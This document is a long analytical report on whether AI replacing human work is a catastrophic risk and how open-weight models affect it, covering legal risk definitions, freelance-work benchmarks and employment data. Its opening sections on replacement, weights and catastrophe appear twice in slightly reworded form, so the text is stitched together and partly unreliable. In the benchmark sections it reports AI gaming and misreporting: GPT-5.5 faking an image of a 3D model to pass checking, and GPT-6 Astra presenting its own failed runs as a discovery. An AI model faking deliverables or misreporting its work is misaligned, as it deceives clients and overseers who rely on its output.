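# Whether AI That Replaces People Across Society Is a Credible Catastrophic Risk, and How Open Release of Models Affects It

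## What it would mean for AI to replace people, and what open weights are

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm without an accident or attack, by doing people's work more cheaply than they can. In his newsletter letter *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) wrote that if AI becomes cheaper and better than many people at most of the work they can do, "swaths of humanity" will stop contributing economic value, and that their rights may weaken as a result.

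Ng's model was the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or other natural resources can end up less democratic than similar countries without them. A ruler with oil can hire foreign contractors to pump it and spend the proceeds on security forces. The ruler hardly needs the local population for any of this, and so gains little by educating them or respecting their civil rights. Ng thought AI might put other countries in that position within a few decades if many people no longer mattered to the economy and only a few had access to the AI that did. The remedy in the letter, which Ng prefaced with "I'm not sure", was to make AI tools cheap and teach as many people as possible to use them. Two years later, in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argued nearly the opposite, that releasing AGI widely would itself cause people to be replaced. AGI, or artificial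 general intelligence, here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a human expert, without supervision.

The investor Marc Andreessen had argued that AI wouldn't stay in a few hands, because a company with a good product wants to sell it to everyone, as Tesla does with cars. Ng had already replied that Tesla sells cars to people who earn enough to buy one. It's a good reply, but it also raises a problem for Ng's own remedy, because a cheap tool keeps its user in work only if the user and the tool together can do something that the tool can't do alone.

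### Replacement and augmentation

AI augments a person when it makes them more productive but they are still needed. It replaces a person when it does the job, or fills the role, in their place. A rough test is whether whoever pays for the work would still get what they want without the person. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a model, corrects it and then negotiates over it is augmented, because the client still needs the lawyer's corrections and negotiation. If the client can get an equally good contract straight from the model, AI has replaced the lawyer.

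Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. Suppose ten translators each become twice as productive, but their customers want only 50% more translation. Eight translators can now do all the work, so two lose their jobs. But the eight are still necessary, so if demand grows further, the employer has to hire more. Under full replacement, the employer would meet that demand with more computer chips instead of hiring translators.

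People also fill roles whose importance has little to do with pay. Officials decide how rules apply to particular families, and soldiers carry weapons under orders; either can refuse. Teachers pass on what a society knows and cares about. Companions are usually unpaid, and often influence a person more than any employer does. Companies already sell AI for some of these roles. Aguirre points to Replika and Character.AI, whose users talk to simulated friends, therapists and lovers. Most of this would not show up in wage statistics, because friends are not paid.

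AI can also take over a person's role while the person keeps the title. An official who signs whatever the model drafted, with no time to read it, has already lost the role in this way. Aguirre expects people to keep arguing about whether AI may give medical advice, practise law or run a company while AI does all three in practice.

Aguirre distinguishes replacing humans, one job or role at a time, from replacing humanity, in which machines run the economy, make the decisions and determine what counts as true. The first is happening now in some places. Most of the disagreement is about whether enough of it would add up to replacing humanity, which is much harder to say.

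### Weights, and what it takes to use them

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a big model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training starts with the weights set roughly at random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text with the next word fragment held back, and the model produces a probability for every fragment that might come next. If the right fragment got probability *p*, the program records a loss of *L* = −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1. The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. Afterwards they train the model further on examples of good answers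 and on tasks with checkable results, and they also train it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training works by changing the same weights, so the safeguards it produces are part of the weights too.

Anyone who has a model's weights has the model itself. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines an open model as one whose weights anyone can download online. A closed model runs only on machines that its developer chooses, and customers reach it through an app or a paid interface. The developer can watch how people use it, block those who abuse it, and change it without telling anyone.

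An open model gives the user the control that the developer would otherwise keep. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without sending private data elsewhere, stay on the same version for as long as they like, and train it further for their own purposes (fine-tuning). They can do all this unobserved and can also share copies, which is why CSET warns that nobody can close a model again after opening it.

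But people need suitable hardware to run an open model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, meaning whether people can use what a developer has published. One of its examples is Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the weights alone fill 405 gigabytes of memory, while an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, holds 80. Running this compressed version takes at least eight H100s. Running the model at the original two bytes per weight, with the longest inputs it accepts, takes twelve. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost $200,000 to $300,000, excluding servers. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open model, needed eight of a larger chip, for about $256,000. But a model with 8 billion weights, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model, could run on a personal computer.

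Those prices are from early 2025 and will have changed, but the general pattern matters more than the exact figures. Few households could host the large models, but a medium-sized company or a government ministry could, and people who can't buy the chips can rent them by the hour. Every task a model performs uses compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them, so a free copy of even a brilliant model is of little use to someone without compute.

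Open-weight models are often called "open source", usually wrongly. Software has to meet ten criteria to count as open source, and CSET gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example of an open model whose licence departs from them. Many developers also withhold the training data, the code, or a proper account of how they built the model. Someone with only the weights can use and alter a model, but would need nearly all of those other materials to rebuild it. Without the training data, it is also harder to explain why the model behaves as it does.

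### What would make it a catastrophe

Even an enormous economic shock can be temporary. In the Great Depression about a quarter of American workers had no job, but a decade or so later employers were short of workers, because the economy still ran on human labour and the people who had suffered could still vote, strike and take a job. To be a catastrophe, mass replacement would have to reach most people across many countries and last for generations. I expect the possibility of recovery to be the hardest thing to judge, since harm can last for decades and still be fixable. It stops being fixable when the people harmed no longer have the income, votes or bargaining power to change their situation.

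## What it would mean for AI to replace people, and what open weights are

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm without any accident or attack, by doing people's work more cheaply than they can. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) described this worry in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter to newsletter readers. He wrote that if AI becomes cheaper and better than many people at most of the work they can do, "swaths of humanity" will stop contributing economic value, and their rights may weaken as a result.

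Ng's model was the resource curse, the observation that countries rich in oil or other natural resources can end up less democratic than similar countries without them. A ruler with oil can hire foreign contractors to pump it and spend the proceeds on security forces. Little of this requires the local population, so the ruler gains little by educating them or respecting their civil rights. Ng thought AI might put other countries in that position within a few decades if many people no longer matter to the economy and only a few have access to the AI that does. The letter's remedy, which Ng prefaced with "I'm not sure", was to make AI tools cheap and teach as many people as possible to understand them. Two years later, the physicist Aguirre (2025) took nearly the opposite view in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, arguing that wide release of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would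 itself cause the replacement. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a human expert, without supervision.

Ng had already answered an objection from the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that AI wouldn't stay in a few hands because a company with a good product wants to sell it to as many people as possible, as Tesla does with cars. Ng replied that Tesla sells cars to people who earn enough to buy one. The reply is good, but it also raises a problem for Ng's own remedy, because a cheap tool keeps its user in work only if the user and the tool together can do something that the tool can't do alone.

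### Replacement and augmentation

AI replaces a person when it does their job or fills their role, and augments them when it makes them more productive but they are still needed. A rough test is whether whoever pays for the work would still get what they want without the person. If a lawyer drafts a contract with a model, corrects it and then negotiates over it, the client still needs the lawyer. But the model has replaced the lawyer if the client can get an equally good contract directly from it.

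Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. Suppose ten translators each become twice as productive, but their customers want only 50% more translation. Eight translators can do the work, so two lose their jobs. But the eight are still necessary, and if demand grows further, the employer has to hire. Under full replacement, the employer would meet that demand by adding computer chips instead of hiring translators.

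People also fill roles whose importance has little to do with what they earn. An official decides how a rule applies to a particular family, and a soldier carries a weapon on someone else's orders; either can refuse. Teachers pass on what a society knows and cares about. A companion may influence a person more than any employer does. Companies already sell AI for some of these roles. Aguirre points to Replika and Character.AI, whose users talk to simulated friends, therapists and lovers. Wage statistics would miss much of this replacement, since companions are usually unpaid.

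A person can also keep a job title after AI has taken over the role, as when an official signs whatever a model drafts, with no time to read it. Aguirre expects AI to give medical advice, practise law and run companies in practice while people are still arguing about whether it should be allowed to.

Aguirre distinguishes replacing humans, one job or role at a time, from replacing humanity, where machines run the economy and determine what counts as true. Individual replacement is already happening in some places. It is much harder to say whether enough of it would add up to replacing humanity, and most of the disagreement is about that.

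### Weights, and what it takes to use them

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training starts with the weights set more or less at random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every word fragment that might come next. If it gave the right fragment probability *p*, the program records a loss of *L* = −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1. The program then calculates, for each weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and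 on tasks with checkable results, and at this stage they also teach it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training adjusts the same weights, so the tendency to refuse is stored in them along with everything else the model has learned.

Whoever has the weights can run the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines an open model as one whose weights are online for anyone to download. A closed model runs only on machines that its developer chooses, and customers reach it through an app or a paid interface. The developer can watch how people use the model, block those who abuse it, and change the model without telling anyone.

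An open model gives that control to the user. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without sending private data elsewhere, stay on the same version for as long as they like, and train it further for their own purposes (fine-tuning). They can do all this unobserved, and they can pass copies on. CSET warns that once a model is open, nobody can close it again.

The need for suitable hardware limits who can use open weights, though. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, meaning whether people can actually use what a developer has published. One of its examples is Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights. When compressed to one byte each, the weights alone fill 405 gigabytes of memory, while an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, holds 80. Running the model takes at least eight of these chips, or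 twelve at the original two bytes per weight and with the longest inputs it accepts. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost $200,000 to $300,000, not including servers. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open model, needed eight larger chips, costing about $256,000. But a model with 8 billion weights, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model, could run on a personal computer.

Those prices are from early 2025 and will be out of date, but the pattern matters more than the figures. Few households could host the large models, but a medium-sized company or a government ministry could, and people who can't buy the chips can rent them by the hour. Every task a model performs uses compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them, so a free copy of even a brilliant model is of little use to someone without compute.

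Models with open weights are often called "open source", but the term can be misleading. Software must meet ten criteria to count as open source, and CSET gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example of an open model whose licence does not meet them all. Developers may also withhold the training data, the code, or a proper account of how they built the model. Someone with only the weights can use and alter a model, but would need nearly all the rest to rebuild it.

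### What would count as a catastrophe

To differ from an ordinary economic shock, mass replacement would have to affect most people across many countries, last for generations, and leave little possibility of recovery. In the Great Depression about a quarter of American workers had no job, but a decade or so later employers were short of workers, because the economy still ran on human labour. Lasting for generations would not by itself rule out recovery, since a bad situation can persist for decades and still be fixable. It stops being fixable when the people it harms no longer have the income, votes or bargaining power to change it. A well-fed population that had permanently lost its say would meet this standard, though many people would rank that well below mass starvation.

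The law defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a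 human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Mass replacement falls outside almost every part of this definition. It would not be a single incident, and lost wages are hard to count as damaged property. An AI that does accounting as instructed commits no crime and evades no one's control. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a federal agency that lawfully replaced its officials with AI would be exempt regardless of the consequences. The legislature said it was concerned about "malicious uses and malfunctions", but mass replacement would come from products that work as intended.

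European rules leave more room for counting replacement as a risk. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk can arise from foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole", provided that the risk is specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and can spread at scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply, according to the experts who chaired its drafting (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, none of which is replacement: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but a society could hand over most of its work to models that obey every instruction.

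But signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. The code treats irreversibility as one mark of a systemic risk, and a developer's release strategy as one possible source. So mass replacement could count as a systemic risk under the European definition, but only if a company put it on its own list of risks, and the code has no threshold or test for it.

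The laboratories' own frameworks also describe risk broadly but list only a few specific dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Mass replacement could easily fit that meaning. But the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The automated research threshold does measure replacement directly. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could substitute for all of its own research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. However, the threshold is meant to address runaway AI progress, not the loss of researchers' jobs. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)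 has a similar threshold for similar reasons, and it has no category for mass job loss.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Mass replacement would be large enough to meet that threshold, but it is less clear that it would count as damage, because total output might rise while money moved from workers to owners. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is also plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, takes its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion from California and its four categories from Europe.

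None of this is evidence that mass replacement is harmless. Regulators and laboratories built these definitions around events with a date and a cause, which are easier to test for and report. As a result, no company has a clear duty to measure the risk of mass replacement.

### The five links

The blogger jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, complained that few people discuss job loss as something that could be catastrophic. The post drew on a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues about gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work on which that influence depends. It was candid that the story needs several debatable assumptions. Set out in order, the argument needs five links:

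1. AI can do most work. This has to include the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. One reader of the post objected that human abilities aren't a fixed list: nobody programmed 500 years ago, and AI may open up kinds of work that nobody can yet imagine. For the link to hold, AI would have to be better at most of the new work as well.
2. Employers, governments and private people adopt it, despite the cost, the law and any preference for dealing with a human.
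3. Income leaves workers and goes to whoever owns the models, the chips and other scarce things.
4. Power follows income. Pensioners are an awkward case for this link, since they earn no wages and politicians court them anyway.
5. Nothing reverses the process, whether elections, taxes, public anger or a deliberate decision to stop.

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each link had an 80% chance once the earlier ones held, the chain would have a chance of about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that modest disagreements about each link can greatly change the result. Open weights could make some links more likely and others less likely, since cheap models that anyone can run may speed up adoption but also spread the income more widely.

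The multiplication leaves out one route that does not require the third link. A government that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI could stop depending on its people while their wages were still good.

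## What AI can do now, and what has happened to jobs and pay

The links about what AI can do and whether employers adopt it are the easiest of the five to check, because researchers can test models on real jobs and governments count who has work. Models became far better at paid work during 2026, but so far economists have found an effect on employment mainly among young people entering office jobs, and not in every country.

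### Tests on paid work

Most AI tests resemble exams, and a model can do well in exams while being little use to an employer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a job. It contains 240 projects, most of them from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people for single pieces of work. Each project consists of a brief, any files needed, and the finished product a professional made. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large ones raise the averages to about 29 hours and $633.

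An AI agent, a model that can operate software and carry out many steps by itself, gets the brief and the files and has to complete the whole project. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the majority finds the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for almost finished work.

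In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It completed projects worth $1,720 out of about $144,000, or 1.2%, so it had succeeded mostly on cheap ones. Many of the agents' failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Scale AI, the data company that built the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation and that AI's immediate effect would be to augment human work.

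That was a fair reading of 2.5%, but the number is now out of date. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

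Better models account for only part of the rise in scores. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. An employer could use the same set-up, so the higher scores are a fair measure of what AI can now do, though a less exact measure of how fast the models themselves improved.

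The Center also found that the models' success rates on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human's working time increased. In programming, by contrast, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, and researchers often summarise a model's ability by the length of task it can handle. On the freelance projects, models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and at playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

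### When it pays to try AI first

An automation rate of 41% doesn't mean that clients can do without 41% of freelancers, because a client doesn't know in advance which projects the AI will get right. Suppose the client tries AI first and hires a person only if the result isn't good enough. Let *H* be the professional's price, *a* the cost of running the AI, *v* the cost of checking its work, and *p* the chance that the work is acceptable. The client always pays *a* + *v*, and also pays *H* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost is therefore *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H*, which is lower than *H* only if

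*a* + *v* < *pH*.

When the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time, trying it first on a $200 project saved money on average only if the attempt cost less than $5. At a 41.3% success rate, that limit is about $83, and for a project at the average price of $633 it is about $261. In the mid-2026 tests, the Center capped Fable 5's cost at $150 per project. At the full $150, trying the AI first would on average lose money on a $200 project and save money on a $633 one.

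This is a simplification, because the chance of success differs between kinds of work and a failed attempt may cause a client to miss a deadline as well as lose a fee. But it shows how adoption could stay near zero while models improve a great deal, then spread quickly once *pH* exceeds the cost of trying. On these numbers, adoption would start with expensive work.

Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, which they call autoflation. They take the whole set of projects, give each one to whichever of the human or the AI produces acceptable work more cheaply, and calculate how far the total bill falls:

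autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ) / Σ *H*ᵢ

Here *H*ᵢ is the human price of project *i* and *A*ᵢ is the AI's cost, which is set to infinity if the AI fails. If AI could do 40% of the projects by value at a quarter of the human price, autoflation would be 30%. A real client would save less, because the measure leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work and the money spent on failed attempts.

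Running costs vary widely even for one model. On a programming test called FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" setting and $44.70 at its maximum, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The maximum setting also scored worse than the one just below it. Anthropic priced the model 20% below the previous version, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, still thought it wasn't worth its price for many tasks.

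The cost of checking may be harder to reduce. Human evaluators in the original study needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a real client would not have. The Center also tried to automate the checking. It adjusted an AI judge until its pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators, then used it on newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. Catching this required inspecting the 3D file, and agents were still poor at operating that kind of software.

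AI models are getting better at using ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, and takes about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If automated checking becomes reliable, *v* will fall for every kind of work at once. Until then, clients need the work checked by someone who could have done it, or who at least knows what good work looks like.

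### What the tests leave out

Freelance projects suit AI partly because the brief and attached files contain everything the worker needs to know, whereas employees usually have to find out what their employer wants. To test this, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

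*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much the tested models could write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models, a mistake that a good junior researcher would have caught before handing in the report.

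*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models also fell short of the standard for employees. This is useful evidence against reading 41% as "nearly half of office work", but it comes from a few tasks at one unusual employer. Epoch had also removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, it will keep showing AI failing at the tasks that remain, however much work AI takes over.

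The Remote Labor Index also leaves out a lot of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking with the client (such as tutoring), projects that need a team (such as project management), physical work, and work whose results take time to appear. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and includes little that resembles what most nurses, cooks, electricians and shop assistants do.

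The best results in physical work are still demonstrations. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 proof of concept, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a general-purpose robot in a real factory, but the robot still failed about once in every 25 attempts, and somebody has to deal with those failures. Physical replacement would probably spread more slowly than software because a robot has to be built, delivered and maintained for every place where it works.

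A deeper gap in the evidence is that nobody can test a model on the new jobs that displaced workers might move into. Mazeika and colleagues argue that these jobs are where AI differs from earlier machines. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but those people could learn other work that calculators couldn't do. Developers are building AI to automate human intelligence itself, so a system that could do all of today's remote work without being specially prepared for it would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too.

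The argument depends heavily on the phrase about special preparation. If models improved on freelance projects because developers trained them on many similar ones, a new kind of job would need new training, and people might hold it for a few years before AI could do it. If the improvement came from general ability, that period might be only a few months. The scores alone can't distinguish these two explanations, and which one is right matters more to the argument than whether the next model gets 50% or 60%.

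### Whether developers aim at replacement

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI, which the company set out to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only helped people do their work would not meet this definition. The charter also commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit everyone.

Mechanize, a startup that former Epoch AI researchers launched in 2025, aims to automate the whole economy. Its founders estimated the potential market by adding up what people earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise office tasks and are scored. This kind of special preparation makes test scores hard to interpret.

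Companies often fail to reach their goals, so none of this shows that full replacement will happen. But it weakens the reassuring idea that AI will end up helping people rather than replacing them because it is meant to help. Developers are spending heavily on AI that can do tasks without a person, and a product that still needs one falls short of the goal as OpenAI defines it.

Anthropic's Economic Index reports sort uses of Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task with little further involvement, and augmentation, where the user works on the task with Claude or learns from Claude. In the September 2025 report, 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface was automation. In the chat app, 49% of use was automation and 47% was augmentation. By November 2025, augmentation in the app was ahead again, 52% to 45%.

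Those figures predate Fable 5, and what Anthropic calls "automation" is much weaker than replacement. Someone who asks Claude to write a whole email is automating the email, but may keep their job and send more emails. The business figure is more informative because companies that build Claude into their own software mostly leave people out of the individual task, even if they still employ the same people to do something else.

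### Jobs and pay so far

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But hiring had stalled, and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 from the month before, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). AI had by then learned to do two-fifths of a set of freelance projects, though one could not infer this from the job totals alone.

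The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers in "exposed" occupations, where a language model could do many of the tasks or greatly speed them up. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. This doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs.

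The three economists had found a 13% relative decline in employment a year earlier, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). That study used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. The economists compared workers within the same firm to control for anything that affected the whole firm, such as a fall in sales. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and there was no similar decline where they used it mainly to augment their work. Pay had changed much less than employment.

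The difference between automating and augmenting occupations best fits the replacement argument. A general slump can't easily explain it, because a slump's effects should not depend on how people use Claude. But the finding measures a gap between groups, and that gap could grow because the comparison group is doing well.

In France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, though total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which is hard to attribute to AI.

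ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few months after central banks began raising interest rates sharply and just as technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom. In a simple before-and-after comparison, some of the effects of those changes on jobs will look like effects of AI. The payroll study reduces this problem by comparing workers within the same firm, and its results did not depend on computer occupations alone. But it can't fully rule out that something other than AI hurt beginners in office jobs across many firms.

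Layoffs are easier to count, though companies decide which causes to report. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while employers across the country typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. But the pace has risen. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. If the two counts are comparable, nearly half of Goldman's total came in those six months, out of 42.

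Both counts could be too high or too low. A company might blame AI for layoffs because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or might not mention AI in order to protect its reputation. Neither count includes people whom companies would have hired if not for AI. Goldman also thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. For now, building data centres may employ more people than companies say they have laid off because of AI. Few laid-off graphic designers will get these construction jobs, which last only until the data centres are built.

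Freelancers have less protection than employees, so effects on their pay may appear sooner. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories of work most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while hourly rates became more useful. Demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

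One plausible explanation is that AI has improved the quality of mediocre freelancers' work, so clients have less reason to pay for skilled freelancers. That would be augmentation, but it would still reduce their income. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports more encouraging results from a study with Upwork, in which AI-related projects on the platform had larger budgets and more hours of work. Both this and the earlier finding can be true, since the freelancers who lose copywriting contracts may not be the ones who win contracts to build AI systems.

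Figures for the whole economy show little sign of mass replacement. If AI had taken over 5% of all working hours while output stayed the same, output per hour would have risen by about 5.3% (1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.053). In the third quarter of 2026, American output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, 2026). That is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Apollo's chief economist found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker outside the seven largest technology firms (Linford, *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, 2026). Flat margins alone would prove little, since competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, but together with ordinary productivity growth they suggest that most companies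 haven't yet replaced many people.

The share of income going to workers looks more worrying. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). But the share has been drifting down since about 1970, so most of the fall happened before modern AI existed. It can also fall without anyone losing a job, if profits grow faster than pay. Gross domestic income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so buying large numbers of them lowers the workers' share even if wages don't change.

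### Why AI can improve so much with so little effect on employment

However capable AI is, it affects only the work that people give it. Suppose, to take invented figures, that people do 30% of all work at computers, AI could do 40% of that, and employers have handed over a tenth of what it could do. Then AI has taken over 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.2% of all work. Even if the 40% doubled overnight, the result would be only 2.4%, and the change would be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. The fraction that employers hand over matters as much as the fraction that AI can do, and it depends on things that change more slowly, such as contracts, regulation, liability and how offices are organised.

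The delay can be long. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but American manufacturers saw big productivity gains only in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt factories around the motors instead of just replacing steam engines with them. AI should spread faster, since it arrives over the internet and most offices already have the computers. But the models that score above 40% on freelance projects are only weeks old, and no employment statistic yet published could reflect much use of them.

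Employers also tend to cut hiring before they lay people off. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people loses 10% of its staff each year to retirement and other jobs. If it replaces only half of them, it shrinks by 50 people in the first year without laying anyone off. This affects the people it would otherwise have hired, many of whom are young. They may take a worse job or stay in education, so they won't necessarily be counted as unemployed.

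This also explains how the French results can be consistent with each other. If permanent hires of young people equal 3% of a workforce each year, and employers cut that hiring by a tenth, headcount falls by only 0.3% in a year. A study could easily detect the drop in hiring and miss the drop in headcount. So the lack of a fall in total employment is weak evidence against an effect on beginners, though it is fairly good evidence that the effect on everyone else has been small.

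Cheaper work can also create more demand, which may keep people employed alongside the AI, though how far that can go is a question for economic theory. The simplest explanation is that AI is less useful in most jobs than the tests suggest, and this may be right. Epoch's results suggest this. When a model meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the other 35%, and starting again is sometimes quicker.

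### Figures that would separate a slow start from a false alarm

In 2026, a slow start to AI replacing workers would look almost the same as a false alarm, but the ages of the people affected should help distinguish them later. If AI is replacing beginners, the gap should spread to older workers as models become able to do more experienced people's jobs, and today's 22-year-olds should still be behind when they are 30. If high interest rates or the end of a hiring boom caused the gap, it should close as those effects fade, and hiring in exposed and unexposed jobs should recover together.

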